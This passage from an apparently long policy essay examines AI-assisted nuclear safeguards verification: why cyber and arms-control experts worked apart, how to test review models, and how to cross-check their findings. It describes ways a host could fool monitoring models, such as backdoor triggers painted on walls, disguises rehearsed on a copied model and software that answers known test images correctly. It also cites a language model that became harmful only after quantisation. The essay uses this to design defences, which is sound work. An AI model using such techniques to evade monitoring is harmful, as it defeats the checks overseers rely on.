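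*Artificial Intelligence, Nuclear Security, and the International Legal Framework* (Nilsson, 2025) describes non-proliferation and nuclear security as two sectors with different objectives. Each state is responsible for its own nuclear security, and the IAEA's nuclear security division helps "upon request", according to an agency job notice. Safeguards inspectors, by contrast, have to consider that the state itself may be cheating. A plant operator is the defender when the agency advises it on keeping hackers out, but a possible attacker when the agency checks the plant's surveillance footage. This may give the agency a good reason to keep its advisers and inspectors apart, although that is an inference and not an official explanation.

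An organisation chart doesn't show how often people in different departments talk to each other. Nilsson worked in the Department of Safeguards before directing the agency's nuclear security office from 2002 to 2011, so at least one senior official has worked in both areas. The Department of Safeguards also employs security specialists, so its verification work has some cyber expertise.

It is less clear who would be responsible for a review model that inspectors train on a host's footage with software from an outside laboratory. Good network security would not catch a false label or a pattern painted on a wall, because neither involves breaking into anything.

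### The State Department's reorganisation

Until 2025, the US State Department ran arms control and cyber diplomacy through separate chains of command. One under secretary oversaw the arms control and nonproliferation bureaus. The Bureau of Cyberspace and Digital Policy reported to the deputy secretary, according to Defense One's *Read the State Department's new org chart* (2025).

In April 2025 Secretary of State Marco Rubio announced a State Department reorganisation that would cut US-based staff by 15%, according to *State Reorganization to Merge Arms Control, Nonproliferation Offices* (Kimball, 2025). The plan moved the cyber bureau under the department's economic growth office and created a Bureau of Emerging Threats in the arms control wing. Chris Painter, the top US cyber diplomat from 2011 to 2017, told Cybersecurity Dive that hard security issues would probably get less attention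 in an economic chain of command. The Carnegie Endowment thought the plan could strengthen the arms control wing, but questioned what resources its programmes and staff would have.

The State Department's new structure took effect in July 2025. Thomas DiNanno, the under secretary in charge of the arms control wing, told a Senate committee the following March that a single bureau now handles both arms control and nonproliferation (*Arms Control and Transforming International Security Functions at the State Department*, 2026). Alongside the older cyber bureau, the Bureau of Emerging Threats leads the department's work on cyber threats to national security. Its five offices include one for cybersecurity and one for disruptive technology, according to Security Today's *State Department Launches Bureau of Emerging Threats* (2026). *HR 5247* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2025), a bill introduced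 in September 2025, would make one under secretary legally responsible for both arms control and emerging threats.

The reorganisation has brought some cyber specialists closer to arms control but has also split cyber diplomacy between two chains of command. DiNanno presented the new bureau's cyber work mainly as a response to adversaries' attacks, which is different from securing the tools inspectors use.

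An AI verification system for the Biological Weapons Convention may soon provide a practical test. President Trump has called for such a system, and DiNanno said the arms control bureau was trying to make it a reality "in the very near term". The officials promoting it now report to the same person as the officials who follow threats to AI.

Having the same boss may not be enough to make them cooperate. The old arms control and nonproliferation bureaus also had the same boss, and DiNanno said they were often at odds. The division of offices is the best-documented explanation, but this example suggests that reorganizing offices has a limited effect.

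### One word, several meanings

Specialists who do meet may misunderstand each other. To a cyber specialist, "authentication" usually means checking a user's identity, as Vavrek and colleagues point out, but a warhead inspector uses it to mean gaining confidence in a measuring device. If an inspector asks whether a detector has passed authentication, a network engineer might say yes because the detector connected with a valid key, even though nobody has opened the case to look for hidden parts.

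Arms control specialists don't use the word "authentication" consistently either. Kouzes, Bratcher and colleagues (2001), in *Authentication Procedures*, noted that Americans applied it to equipment while the IAEA applied it to data. The IAEA called checking equipment "vulnerability assessment", a term Americans typically used for the host's search for ways a system might leak secrets. Kouzes (2001), in *A Dictionary for Transparency*, gave three entries for authentication and two meanings for certification. A consultant was still explaining the problem to colleagues in *Authentication in Arms Control* (Tolk, 2015).

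The confusion over definitions is well documented, but it does little to explain why cyber and arms control experts have worked apart. Kouzes and the others noticed the conflicting definitions because they were already working with people from other technical communities.

### Treaties about things that people can count

Arms control treaties mostly limit physical objects, so people who learned to verify them had little reason to study software. Under New START, the two sides reported the actual number of weapons on their ballistic missiles, and inspectors could check it, according to the Arms Control Association's *Deter and Downsize*. An earlier treaty, on intermediate-range missiles, banned the Soviet SS-20 but not the SS-25, which looked the same from the outside. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes how inspectors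 told them apart by measuring neutrons from the warheads.

Software is also hard to regulate by treaty. Roguski (2021), in *An Inspection Regime for Cyber Weapons*, asked whether inspecting such weapons would be "a challenge too far". An article from Uppsala University (June 2026) makes a similar point about AI. Inspectors can test for sarin, which has no civilian use, but the same computer chips can train a medical model or a cyberweapon. AI inspectors would have to judge whether a capability was dangerous, which is harder than finding a banned substance.

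Treaties' documented focus on objects may have kept cyber experts away from arms control, but this is conjecture. New START offers some support for it, because its inspectors used simple neutron counters and did little testing of the software inside them.

There is also evidence against this explanation. Around 2000, American and Russian specialists were planning to measure weapons material in sealed containers at Mayak, a Russian nuclear site. As in a treaty inspection, the task was still to check objects, in this case whether each container held what Russia had declared. But the instruments would process secret data, so both countries needed people who understood computer security. The complexity of the instrument seems to have mattered more than what the inspectors were counting. If so, AI tools should draw the two fields together, although nobody has shown that this is happening.

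### Degrees, pay and the supply of inspectors

Nuclear engineers, diplomats and machine-learning researchers take different degrees and usually apply for different jobs. According to *Counter AI May Be the Most Important AI Battlefront*, an opinion article in The Cipher Brief, few people have expertise in both cybersecurity and machine learning, and many organisations keep their AI developers and security teams apart. Verification would also require knowledge of nuclear facilities, so suitable people must be even rarer.

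Pay probably makes recruitment harder for inspectorates. Uppsala University's article gives salaries of $80,000 to $130,000 a year for inspectors at the IAEA and OPCW, and $500,000 to $3 million for senior machine-learning engineers working on the most advanced AI. But an inspectorate doesn't need someone who can build a frontier model to protect a cask detector, and most security engineers earn far less than those machine-learning engineers. Such high salaries are also too recent to explain why the fields were separate in the 1990s.

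People with different careers have worked together on arms control before. The UN teams that inspected Iraq in the 1990s included scientists, soldiers, diplomats, linguists and computer experts. They worked together because the UN had to assemble an inspectorate quickly and had no model to follow.

A senior adviser at the US State Department who had served on those teams warned in 2021 that the supply of people with such experience was running out. Many inspectors had gained their experience in treaty negotiations or in Iraq, but by 2021 the main negotiating forum in Geneva had held no active arms control negotiations for about twenty years, and the Iraq inspections had ended in 2007. Experts who helped set up the OPCW often had contracts limited to seven years. Young people faced unpaid internships and few permanent jobs, while foundations that had once supported the field were moving their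 money to cyber and AI. A 2026 essay from Pacific Forum makes a similar complaint about nuclear policy and says the loss of New START will speed up the decline.

Both warnings come from people inside the field, and the 2021 warning included the caveat that the damage was hard to quantify. The IAEA's figures suggest that its own inspectorate has grown slightly rather than shrunk. An IAEA presentation lists 246 inspectors in its operations divisions at the end of 2008, and a later IAEA brochure gives about 275, though the two counts may not cover the same jobs. A head count doesn't measure how experienced the inspectors are or whether national governments have enough experts of their own.

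Neither warning was about AI verification tools. A shortage of inspectors could leave fewer people to notice a model's mistakes, but it doesn't explain the separation well, because the fields were also separate when experienced inspectors were plentiful. The shortage could even bring them closer. The State Department adviser expected nonproliferation to depend increasingly on people with careers in better-paid professions, including cyber and AI.

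### Secrets and separate forums

Secrecy limits who can work on verification. A university researcher can't normally test a detector on a real warhead or examine safeguards footage from someone else's reactor. The IAEA has promised to protect the information that states give it, and its *Development and Implementation Support (D&IS) Programme for Nuclear Verification* lists confidentiality among the safeguards department's technical tasks. Nilsson writes that background information from the nuclear sector and law enforcement is often confidential, which can leave an AI system without enough relevant data.

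AI companies also keep secrets. Experts at a Washington meeting in 2025 said that without a trusted government body to deal with the companies, information sharing remained largely voluntary and occasional. Officials therefore had to rely on what the companies chose to disclose.

But secrecy has also given arms control a reason to hire computer specialists. Inspectors must not see secret measurements of a warhead, so engineers in the 1990s and 2000s developed "information barriers". These process the measurements inside a closed system and release only an agreed result, such as whether the item matches the declaration. The inspector has to trust a computer whose raw data are hidden, so specialists have to examine its hardware and software carefully.

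Some researchers have tried to get around secrecy by making equipment that outsiders can study. In *Hardware Security at the Limit*, Glaser (2018) presented the vintage-processor detector mentioned earlier, which stores sensitive information only on punched cards. Glaser also invited hardware security researchers to contribute to arms control. Secrecy is therefore a documented obstacle for outsiders, but it doesn't explain divisions between people with security clearances.

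Diplomats have also discussed the two subjects in different meetings. Since 2004, governments have negotiated over state behaviour in cyberspace through UN expert groups and, later, working groups open to all UN members. These talks produced voluntary norms but no inspectorate, so the cyber diplomats had no verification equipment, such as cameras or seals, to protect. The Conference on Disarmament in Geneva negotiated the chemical weapons and test-ban treaties, and finished its work on both before the UN cyber talks began.

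The UN General Assembly's First Committee deals with both cyber security and nuclear disarmament, so the two fields' forums weren't completely separate. Separate meetings might explain why few negotiators know much about software. But diplomats don't usually design monitoring equipment, and showing that this affected the tools would require evidence from the negotiations.

### A shortage of translators

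In July 2025, the Federation of American Scientists and the Future of Life Institute brought together about fifty people from government, industry and universities in Washington. *Artificial Intelligence, Cyber, and Global Risk*, which the Federation published in January 2026, reports that participants saw a growing lack of "translation capacity" between AI developers and government. They used the term for officials' ability to understand what new AI systems can do, how they fail and how secure they are, and to use that knowledge when buying or regulating them.

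Private companies now employ most of the people who understand the most advanced AI, while public bodies with far fewer specialists have to oversee it. Participants contrasted this with nuclear weapons, where governments had much of the expertise. They thought the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation might act as a go-between, but worried that it had too few staff and resources.

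The meeting was mainly about AI in cyberattacks and the protection of AI companies' models, and its findings are the views of a selected group, so it provides only indirect evidence about verification. An inspectorate that builds a review tool on a company's vision model also needs somebody who can question the company's claims. But a small classifier that inspectors trained themselves is much easier to test than a frontier model.

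The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) followed in May and drew on workshops with more than 300 people. It observes that AI brings together communities with very different ideas of risk. National security officials may worry about strategic stability, for example, while cyber experts ask whether AI makes misuse easier. The federation recommends more technical expertise in government and better coordination between fields. Like the earlier meeting, this work covered much more than verification, and it does not measure how much these different priorities hinder cooperation.

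Fujimoto and Benz, both at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, addressed their 2026 paper to AI researchers at one of the field's main conferences. They argue that AI researchers should take a leading role in arms control for military AI and work with diplomats from the start. They think arms control experts aren't ready to verify limits on software that changes quickly and comes largely from private companies, and that AI researchers need to learn how diplomats think about deterrence and verification. Fujimoto and Benz mention the Pugwash Conferences, where scientists discussed nuclear dangers during the Cold War, as a model.

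Most of Fujimoto and Benz's argument concerns agreements to limit AI weapons, so it doesn't show that existing verification tools are insecure. They come closer to that question when they say that international verification would need a computer system that every participant trusted to make sensitive measurements, which they regard as an unprecedented challenge. Yet engineers at American laboratories, including Fujimoto and Benz's own, were already working on a smaller version of this problem a quarter of a century earlier.

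### What the national laboratories did

In September 2000, US officials set up a joint task force on how inspectors could come to trust monitoring equipment. Its members came from the Energy Department's national laboratories, the Pentagon's Defense Threat Reduction Agency and other government bodies. They formed working groups on hardware, software, procedures and policy.

The procedures group recommended that designers plan for an inspector's checks from the start, because adding them later would be expensive. Inspectors should be able to examine all the software, including the source code, and compile it with the same tools. Hardware should have no unnecessary functions, and the operating system should be minimal or absent. An older processor might be better than a faster one with many extra features. Kouzes and colleagues applied these recognisable computer security principles directly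 to arms control.

Kouzes's dictionary, prepared for the planned monitoring at Mayak, borrowed from the Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating the security of computer products. The dictionary has an entry for a "hidden switch", a flaw that lets a device pass its tests and later accept prohibited items. An operator, a sound, radiation or some feature of the object being measured might activate the switch. A hidden switch is very similar to a backdoor in a machine-learning model.

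Russia involved its own security specialists. According to the dictionary, Russian law required government bodies to certify any automated system that processed state secrets, and the certifiers would examine each component and the complete system. Both countries therefore expected arms control and information security experts to work on the same equipment at Mayak.

The IAEA also had contact with the security industry at the time. In October 2000 it helped organise a meeting on Long Island with a US nonproliferation office and Brookhaven National Laboratory. An analyst from the technology research company Gartner led the final discussion (*International Workshop on Information Security* (2000)).

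This cooperation has continued. The National Nuclear Security Administration, part of the Energy Department, provided most of the funding for the Berkeley Lab tamper tests described earlier. The first of those studies paired a nuclear scientist with computer scientists, including Barton Miller, who invented fuzz testing. Sandia's attacks on images of uranium cylinders also combined expertise in safeguards and machine learning.

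Given the laboratories' record, it is too sweeping to say that cyber and arms control experts have worked apart. The wider gap may be between technical laboratories and the officials who negotiate treaties or run inspectorates. New START is consistent with this explanation, because its equipment checks barely covered software even though laboratory experts had written detailed advice about it a decade earlier. But the negotiators may have known about the advice and chosen a device that didn't need it.

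Other evidence also suggests that the separation was incomplete. The 2000 task force had a policy group, and some people have moved between the two fields. Mallory Stewart's essay *Defending weapons inspections from the effects of disinformation* (Stewart, 2021) appears among Sandia's publications. By October 2023, Stewart was the assistant secretary of state for arms control, according to the Institute for Security and Technology.

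Technical experts also disagree among themselves. In *Security Theater in Future Arms Control Regimes* (2010), specialists who look for weaknesses in security devices complain that they often found "security theater" in nuclear safeguards, meaning measures that look impressive but do little to stop a determined adversary. Their work may incline them to see this everywhere, but their complaint suggests that having both kinds of expertise in the same laboratory doesn't guarantee that designers will listen to the people who try to break their equipment.

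AI also makes part of the laboratories' experience harder to apply. They advised keeping software simple enough for an inspector to read, which isn't possible with a large vision model. An engineer who spent years checking detectors for hidden switches would know why a backdoor was dangerous, but would probably need a machine-learning specialist's help to look for one.

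## How can an AI-assisted finding be tested and cross-checked?

Even specialists from both fields working together could not certify that an AI tool is safe from attack. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) reviewed the known attacks and defences in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a report for NIST. They found that many defences are supported by experiments but not by proofs, and they call the design of defences "inherently ad hoc and fallible".

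Some of the limits are mathematical. Detecting an altered input is, in general, as hard as classifying it correctly, which limits what add-ons such as the Fourier detector can do. Researchers have also described a type of backdoor that would, in theory, be undetectable. Formal verification, which proves that a system behaves as intended, might eventually provide guarantees, but it takes substantial resources and does not yet work for today's large models.

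On 9 November 2026, NIST released a draft of a later edition (Hamin, 2026), which concentrates on attacks on AI agents. The draft is open for public comment until 18 December, according to a NIST bulletin (2026), so the 2025 edition remains the latest final version. In June 2026, NIST (2026) also announced a mathematical proof that extends the logic of Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorems to AI. NIST says the proof supports a move towards continuously monitoring and updating AI systems.

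Vassilev and colleagues still recommend testing, because it can make an attack too hard for an adversary who is able or willing to make only a limited effort. But they advise organisations that rely on AI for important decisions to consider other measures too. For an inspectorate, this means assuming that any tool might be compromised and arranging the work so that one compromised tool isn't enough to hide a violation.

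### Testing before use

*Testing and Evaluation of Data Analytic Approaches for Nonproliferation* (Anderson, Stewart and colleagues, 2023), a Sandia-led paper, explains why the usual method of testing a tool on data randomly held out of training is often inadequate in this field. Violations are rare, the available data may not resemble the data the tool will later be used on, and a mistake can have very serious consequences.

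Test data can also leak into development. If developers randomly split one camera's footage into training and test sets, nearly identical frames from the same afternoon will end up in both. The model can then score well because it was trained on almost the same images. Reserving whole months, cameras or facilities for testing gives a more realistic result.

Held-out cases can also leak gradually, as developers test one version after another on them. Suppose developers build 20 versions of a tool, each of which really catches 80% of violations, and test them all on the same 20 staged violations. If the versions' errors are independent, there is about a 76% chance that at least one version will catch 19 or more. The developers might choose that version and report a detection rate of at least 95%, although its higher score was only luck. To avoid this, a separate team could keep a second set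 of cases sealed until the developers have finished.

Tests on rare cases need more examples than developers usually have. To be 95% confident that a tool misses fewer than 5% of violations, inspectors would have to stage 59 violations and see the tool catch every one. For a miss rate below 1%, they would need 299. Staging that many fuel transfers at a working plant is unrealistic, so most cases would have to come from mock-ups or simulations. The tests would then measure only how well the tool handles violations the testers thought of.

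A separate team should also attack the tool. Vassilev and colleagues write that new defences often look very powerful until somebody tries an unforeseen attack, and that researchers who propose a defence should try to break it themselves. For a surveillance model, the team could have the same access as a host, so it could rearrange the scene, film the facility and see the inspectors' questions. In another round, the team could work with the model itself, to show what would happen if somebody stole it.

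Inspectors would need to repeat these tests after every update, even those that look harmless. To run a model on a laptop or camera, engineers often store its weights with fewer digits, a process called quantisation. Vassilev and colleagues cite research in which a language model seemed harmless at full precision but became harmful after being compressed with widely used quantisation methods. Testing only the full-precision version would miss this, so the inspectorate should test the exact file it will use.

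### What the laboratories have developed

Anderson and colleagues describe a Los Alamos National Laboratory framework for testing large models that developers adapt to nonproliferation work. The framework compares models on tasks such as classifying scenes and finding objects in satellite images. In one demonstration, the Los Alamos team compared a transformer, a newer type of model, with convolutional neural networks on images from different regions. Testing by region can reveal that a model works well in one country and badly in another.

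The framework also measures calibration, or whether a model's confidence matches how often it is right. If a well-calibrated model classifies 100 images with 90% confidence in each, about 90 of the classifications should be correct. Calibration matters because an analyst who has time to check only a few results needs to know which ones are doubtful.

Pacific Northwest National Laboratory tested the calibration of NukeLM, a language model that sorts scientific abstracts into 60 disciplines. The team compared three ways of estimating the model's uncertainty. All three gave an accuracy of 67–69%, with confidence off by about 13 percentage points on average. Accuracy alone would not have shown that the set of disciplines the model considered plausible matched the truth 70% of the time with one method and 83% with another. The method that reached 83% took 217 minutes to run, while the others took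 less than three minutes each.

In a third project, Oak Ridge National Laboratory tried to make a model more resistant to noise in spectrograms. At a moderate noise level, the modified model was 40.6% accurate and the original 25%. These figures only weakly support Anderson and colleagues' claim that the method greatly improves resistance to random and adversarial noise. Every percentage they give is a multiple of 1/32, so the test may have used only 32 examples. If so, the improvement at the lowest noise level was one extra correct answer. At another level, the original model did better.

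The same project shows how an explanation can mislead. The team used software that highlights the parts of a spectrogram that most influenced the model's answer. Experts expected the highlighted areas to form vertical stripes, and with the original model they sometimes did. But that model had been trained on ordinary photographs, and a closer look showed that it was classifying those spectrograms as "curtains". An inspector who saw only the highlighted stripes might have concluded that the model was reasoning like an expert.

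Tests are also useful after a tool enters service, because a facility may change its lighting, equipment or routine. Anderson and colleagues suggest watching for shifts in the model's confidence and rechecking its calibration. An adversary might also manipulate the data streams that AI tools generate from surveillance and measurement before they reach the IAEA. In *Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning and Trust*, a paper for the Institute of Nuclear Materials Management, Schanfein and Rynes (2022) propose a simple program that tests how the algorithm makes its decisions and checks over time that its output is still trustworthy. Their abstract describes the method as a blueprint and gives no detection rates.

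An inspectorate could regularly send the tool images with known answers. If the tool failed to recognise a cask that it had recognised every week for a year, somebody may have replaced or damaged the model. The check would miss a backdoor unless one of the images happened to contain the trigger. Malicious software that recognised the test images could answer those correctly and the rest incorrectly, so the inspectorate would have to vary the images and make them look like normal footage.

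*Responsible Artificial Intelligence (AI) for Insider Threat* (Baweja, Barr and Murphy, 2025), from Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, turns general advice into checklists for six kinds of AI system that nuclear facilities might use against dishonest employees. For systems that look for missing nuclear material, it recommends regular tests with realistic diversion scenarios that vary the method, quantity and time taken, and include both sudden and gradual theft. It also recommends that the facility keep its traditional accounting methods running, hold exercises to check that they still work, and have people review the system's logs.

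These recommendations would also suit an inspectorate, provided it ran the tests and kept the logs itself. Baweja and colleagues wrote for facilities that want to catch thieves, but an inspectorate has to consider that the facility's management may be diverting material. The checklists also set no pass mark, so a tool could complete every exercise and still miss many diversions.

In *Artificial Intelligence for (AI) Nuclear Security*, Baweja, Jain and Evans (2025) gathered the views of 15 experts from US national laboratories. They suggest a permanent testbed for evaluating cameras, video analysis, access controls and other systems in a standard way, including the risk that an adversary might exploit them. Foreign partners could visit to learn the methods, and regulators might use the testbed for their own evaluations.

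One of the experts had already tested commercial video software against simulated intrusions at a security perimeter, and found that comparing products' detection and false alarm rates took careful planning. But the testbed is only an idea, and its purpose would be to protect nuclear sites rather than verify a state's commitments. A safeguards version would need mock fuel transfers and a team acting as a dishonest host.

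### A detector trained against a simulated cheater

Human testers may overlook a clever way to cheat, so some researchers use a program to search for one. Dunbrack (2024) tried this on a simulated antineutrino detector for monitoring reactors in a Georgia Tech doctoral dissertation, *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Antineutrino-Based Nuclear Reactor Safeguards*. Antineutrinos are particles that a reactor emits at a rate of about six for every atom that splits. Their number and energies depend on the reactor's power and fuel, so a detector outside the core could in principle reveal that somebody had removed plutonium.

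Earlier work had shown that models trained on a small set of diversion scenarios could detect some new ones but were poorly prepared for the most threatening. Dunbrack therefore created two competing programs, a cheater and a defender. The cheater chose how many fuel assemblies to remove, which ring of the core to take them from, how enriched the replacement uranium would be, and how much power the reactor would produce. The defender adjusted how strongly a classifier changed its weights after each mistake.

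The case study used a design for a small fast reactor called the AFR-100. In each round, the software simulated the altered core, calculated what the detector would record, and measured how often the classifier detected the diversion while keeping false alarms at 5%. It then compared this detection rate with a target. The cheater tried to keep the rate below the target, and the two programs took turns learning.

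The cheater learned much more than the defender, whose adjustments had little effect on the cheater's success. After 100 steps of mostly random choices, the cheater settled almost entirely on one ring and one enrichment level, but its choices of power and number of assemblies alternated between two values. In those first 100 steps, the classifier never exceeded its target when the reactor ran at about 102% of full power. The small increase in power probably helped replace the missing antineutrinos.

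Dunbrack concluded that the models had become only "semi-robust", because they could detect some of the simulated diversions but not all. They also did worse than standard statistical classifiers, though models aimed at particular diversions offered some hope of improvement. *Applied machine learning for next generation nuclear safeguards* (Shoman, Cipiti and colleagues, 2020) is more optimistic, stating that data-driven methods can outperform traditional safeguards but are difficult for operators to interpret. Both can be true, since the methods and measurements differ, but an inspectorate should always compare a new model with the simpler method it would replace.

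The study used only simulations of one reactor design, so its results may not apply to cameras or satellites. Its approach is still promising as a test, because the cheater program found a weak spot that the inspectorate could then examine. Sandia is applying a similar idea to the physical protection of nuclear sites. *Breaking In, Building Better* (Shoman, 2025) describes plans for one program that learns to exploit existing security designs and another that proposes better ones.

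### Looking at what the model skipped

Once a tool is in use, inspectors spend their time on what it flags, so they can discover a missed detection only by looking elsewhere. The simplest method is to review a random sample of unflagged events.

In the Joint Research Centre's example, the Euratom tool picked out 11 events from 700, leaving 689. If one of those 689 shows a hidden transfer and inspectors review 50 at random, they have about a 7% chance of reviewing the right one. If the transfer spans four events, the chance of reviewing at least one of them rises to about 26%. If the host hides one event in every six-month period for five years, and inspectors review 50 at random each period, they have about a 53% chance of reviewing at least one of the ten.

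A host planning a single transfer might accept a 7% risk, but one planning to divert material regularly would probably worry. Inspectors can also sample more events at sites where a violation would be most serious. The events have to be chosen independently of the review tool, because a compromised tool could leave out the hidden event. They should also be chosen after the agency has received the footage, so that the host cannot plan around the selection.

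### Can reviewers resist the tool?

These figures assume that inspectors who open the right event will recognise what it shows. Experiments on visual search suggest they might not. In 2005, the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered images resembling baggage scans. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% of the images did. If inspectors missed 30% of the hidden transfers they opened, their chance of catching at least one in the five-year example would fall from 53% to about 41%.

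People may also rely on AI systems even when the systems are wrong, and Baweja and colleagues refer to a large body of evidence for this. In an experiment published in 1999, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick asked students to monitor gauges in a simple flight simulation. Some students had an automated aid that was usually right but failed to announce certain events. Students without the aid noticed 97% of those events, while students with it noticed 59%. When the aid gave wrong instructions, students followed them about 65% of the time, even though the other instruments contradicted the aid.

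Professional experience reduces this effect but doesn't remove it. In a 2023 study led by Thomas Dratsch, 27 radiologists assessed 50 mammograms with advice they believed came from an AI system. The researchers had deliberately made some of the advice wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the advice was right | Correct when the advice was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
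| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

None of these participants were safeguards inspectors, who may have more time and more reason to be suspicious. Even so, the results undermine the common claim that a tool is safe because a person makes the final decision, since a reviewer who usually agrees with the tool is not an independent check on it.

Reviewers could record their own judgement before seeing the model's. In a 2021 experiment, Zana Buçinca and colleagues found that measures like this, which make people think before accepting advice, reduced over-reliance more than explaining the AI's answer did. Participants liked the most effective designs least, so an inspectorate might have trouble persuading busy staff to use them.

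Another measure comes from airports, where software adds pictures of weapons to some X-ray scans to keep screeners alert and measure how many they miss. An inspectorate could similarly insert pictures of staged transfers among the unflagged events. Reviewers would see suspicious events more often, and managers would learn whether reviewers noticed them. The staged pictures would need a secure label so that nobody later mistook one for evidence against the host.

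### Measuring again

Physical remeasurement doesn't depend on the model at all. If a tool has counted 200 uranium cylinders in an image, inspectors can go to the yard, choose some at random and weigh them or measure their radiation. Dunbrack notes that the IAEA aims for detection probabilities of 20%, 50% or 90% when choosing sample sizes, depending on the risk. A standard approximation for the number of items to check is:

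*n* = *N* × (1 − (1 − *P*)^(1/*D*))

Here *N* is the number of items, *D* is the number that somebody has tampered with, and *P* is the desired chance of selecting at least one tampered item. If the host has emptied 5 of the 200 cylinders, inspectors need to check about 9 for a 20% chance, 26 for a 50% chance and 74 for a 90% chance. The calculation assumes that the measurement always reveals an empty cylinder.

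The sample has to be random here too. If the AI tool chooses which cylinders to inspect based on suspicion, inspectors may find some violations sooner, but an attacker who controls the tool can direct them to full cylinders. A sensible compromise is to check some cylinders recommended by the tool and some chosen at random.

Remeasurement requires access, which the agency has lacked in Iran since 2025. The satellite-based monitoring that Morić and Korda propose would also lack access, at least until both sides allow inspectors to return. In those cases, other sensors have to provide the second check.

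### Sensors that rely on different physics

Two cameras pointing at the same scene can share a weakness. A photograph of a full fuel pond might fool both, and so might a pattern designed to mislead the model that reads their images. A scale or a neutron detector doesn't rely on images, so the photograph would not affect it. The IAEA's cameras at Natanz provided this kind of check on the plant's own instruments during the Stuxnet attack.

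Antineutrino detectors would be an unusual addition because no practical amount of shielding stops the particles, so a host could not hide them by covering the reactor. Work presented in the *Summary of the 16th Applied Antineutrino Physics Workshop 2023* (2024) nevertheless concluded that the detectors would work best as a complement to other safeguards for all reactor types. One reason for caution is that the host can still control the source. In Dunbrack's simulations, slightly changing a nearby reactor's power could delay detection, although too large a change made the deception easier to notice.

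Feeding camera images, weight measurements and radiation readings into a single model can remove the advantage of having different sensors. Vassilev and colleagues report that the intact data do not necessarily compensate when an attacker corrupts one type, so the attack can mislead the whole model. Researchers have also found efficient ways to attack several types of data at once.

Dunbrack avoided a simpler version of this problem by analysing each detector's measurements separately before combining the results. Suppose a diversion makes one detector record fewer particles than expected and another record more. If the software adds the counts first, the two differences can cancel out and make the total look normal, whereas separate analysis would flag both.

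Comparing different kinds of data can also help inspectors tell an attack from a fault. In a study for the NRC, the US nuclear regulator, researchers trained classifiers on equipment readings and computer network data from PUR-1, a fully digital research reactor at Purdue University, using the two kinds of data separately and together. Combining them improved accuracy, though some cyber events made the data harder to collect and line up. The study dealt with a reactor's own security, but an inspectorate could similarly compare a camera's images with a record of the computers that handled them.

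### When two checks share a part

Independent checks are valuable because they are unlikely to all fail. If two sensors each miss 20% of violations and their errors are independent, both will miss 4% of violations (0.2 × 0.2).

Now suppose that both sensors send their data through the same server, and that there is a 10% chance that an attacker has compromised the server and blinded both. In the other 90% of cases, the sensors still miss 4%. The joint miss rate is therefore:

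0.10 + (0.90 × 0.04) = 0.136, or 13.6%

This is more than three times the original figure, although neither sensor has become worse. It is an example of common failure, in which one fault or compromise disables several supposedly independent checks at once.

| Arrangement | Violations missed by every sensor |
|---|---|
| Two sensors, no shared part | 4.0% |
| Two sensors, shared server with a 10% risk | 13.6% |
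| Three sensors, shared server with a 10% risk | 10.7% |
| Two sensors, separate servers with a 10% risk each | 7.8% |
| Two sensors, shared server with a 1% risk | 5.0% |

Adding a third sensor on the same server helps little. The server has a 10% chance of being compromised, which would blind every sensor on it, so the miss rate cannot fall below 10% however many sensors the inspectorate adds. Using separate servers helps more, and protecting the shared server well enough to cut the risk of compromise to 1% helps most.

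The figures are illustrative, and the 10% is harder to estimate than a sensor's ordinary error rate because servers aren't compromised at random. A host that plans to divert material would try to break into both servers before starting. If breaking into the first always let it break into the second, separating them would achieve nothing, and the miss rate would again be 13.6%. Separate servers therefore need different passwords, software and administrators as well as different hardware.

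Shared parts are easy to overlook. Two review tools from different laboratories may use the same large vision model, so one backdoor could affect both. A camera and an electronic seal may rely on the same signature algorithm, and the cryptographic weaknesses announced in December 2026 might affect both. Computer maintenance can also make several systems fail together, without an attacker. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers worldwide, including machines that organisations had counted on as backups for each other.

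An inspectorate could look for single failures that would affect several pieces of evidence by tracing each piece back from the finding to the sensor and listing every supplier, computer, key, model and person along the way. Anything that appears on more than one list deserves attention. This takes no knowledge of machine learning, and it may improve security more than raising a model's test accuracy by a few more points.

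### The dilemma of openness

Letting both sides inspect a model makes it easier to trust but also easier to evade. For example, if the inspectorate gives the host a copy of its cask detector, the host's engineers can check that the model doesn't collect secrets, and their government will find it harder to claim that somebody rigged the result. But the engineers can also try out disguises on their copy until one works.

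Both effects may be smaller than they seem. Vassilev and colleagues point out that organisations may be unable to find weaknesses in a model's weights the way they can audit open-source software. A host that receives millions of weights could run the model but could not rule out a hidden trigger. RAND's experiment suggested that keeping a model secret gives limited protection, although secrecy does stop the host from rehearsing its attack.

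As a compromise, the inspectorate could publish the test procedure and results while keeping the model's weights secret. It could also give the host a cryptographic fingerprint of the model before monitoring begins. In a dispute, a neutral expert could compare the model with the fingerprint to confirm that the inspectorate had not replaced it to produce an accusation. Cryptographers have also developed proofs that a particular secret model produced a particular answer. These proofs are still slow for large models, and they show only that the calculation is correct, so a poisoned model would pass.

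The inspectorate could instead train several models and choose one at random after the footage arrives, much as two sides might do with copies of a detector. The host could inspect all of the models without knowing which one would analyze the footage. However, a good disguise might work against most of them unless they differed substantially, for example in training data and design.

How much openness matters also depends on the result. When a tool flags a transfer, inspectors can show the host the signed picture, and the two sides can argue about the cask instead of the model. When the tool flags nothing, there is no such picture, so other governments need the test results, the random reviews and the evidence from separate sensors to trust that it would have flagged a violation.

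Simple methods ease the dilemma because people can understand how they work. In Dunbrack's study, the statistical classifiers were more effective than the machine-learning models and easier to explain, so an inspectorate could publish them with less risk. A host could still use a published formula against the inspectorate. Dunbrack used a standard statistical measure, chi-square, to calculate the reactor power that would best mask a diversion. But to use this result, a host would have to run its reactor at that power, and other instruments might record the change.

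## What training and institutional rules would reduce the risk?

Random reviews, outside testers and separate sensors protect an inspectorate only if someone is assigned to use them and has the authority to act on the results. A network engineer may notice that a model file has changed without knowing that the model selects which fuel transfers an inspector sees. An inspector who sees an odd mark on a wall may not know that it could be a trigger. Training can help both recognise the problem, and rules can specify whom they tell and what happens next.

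### How two allies lost confidence

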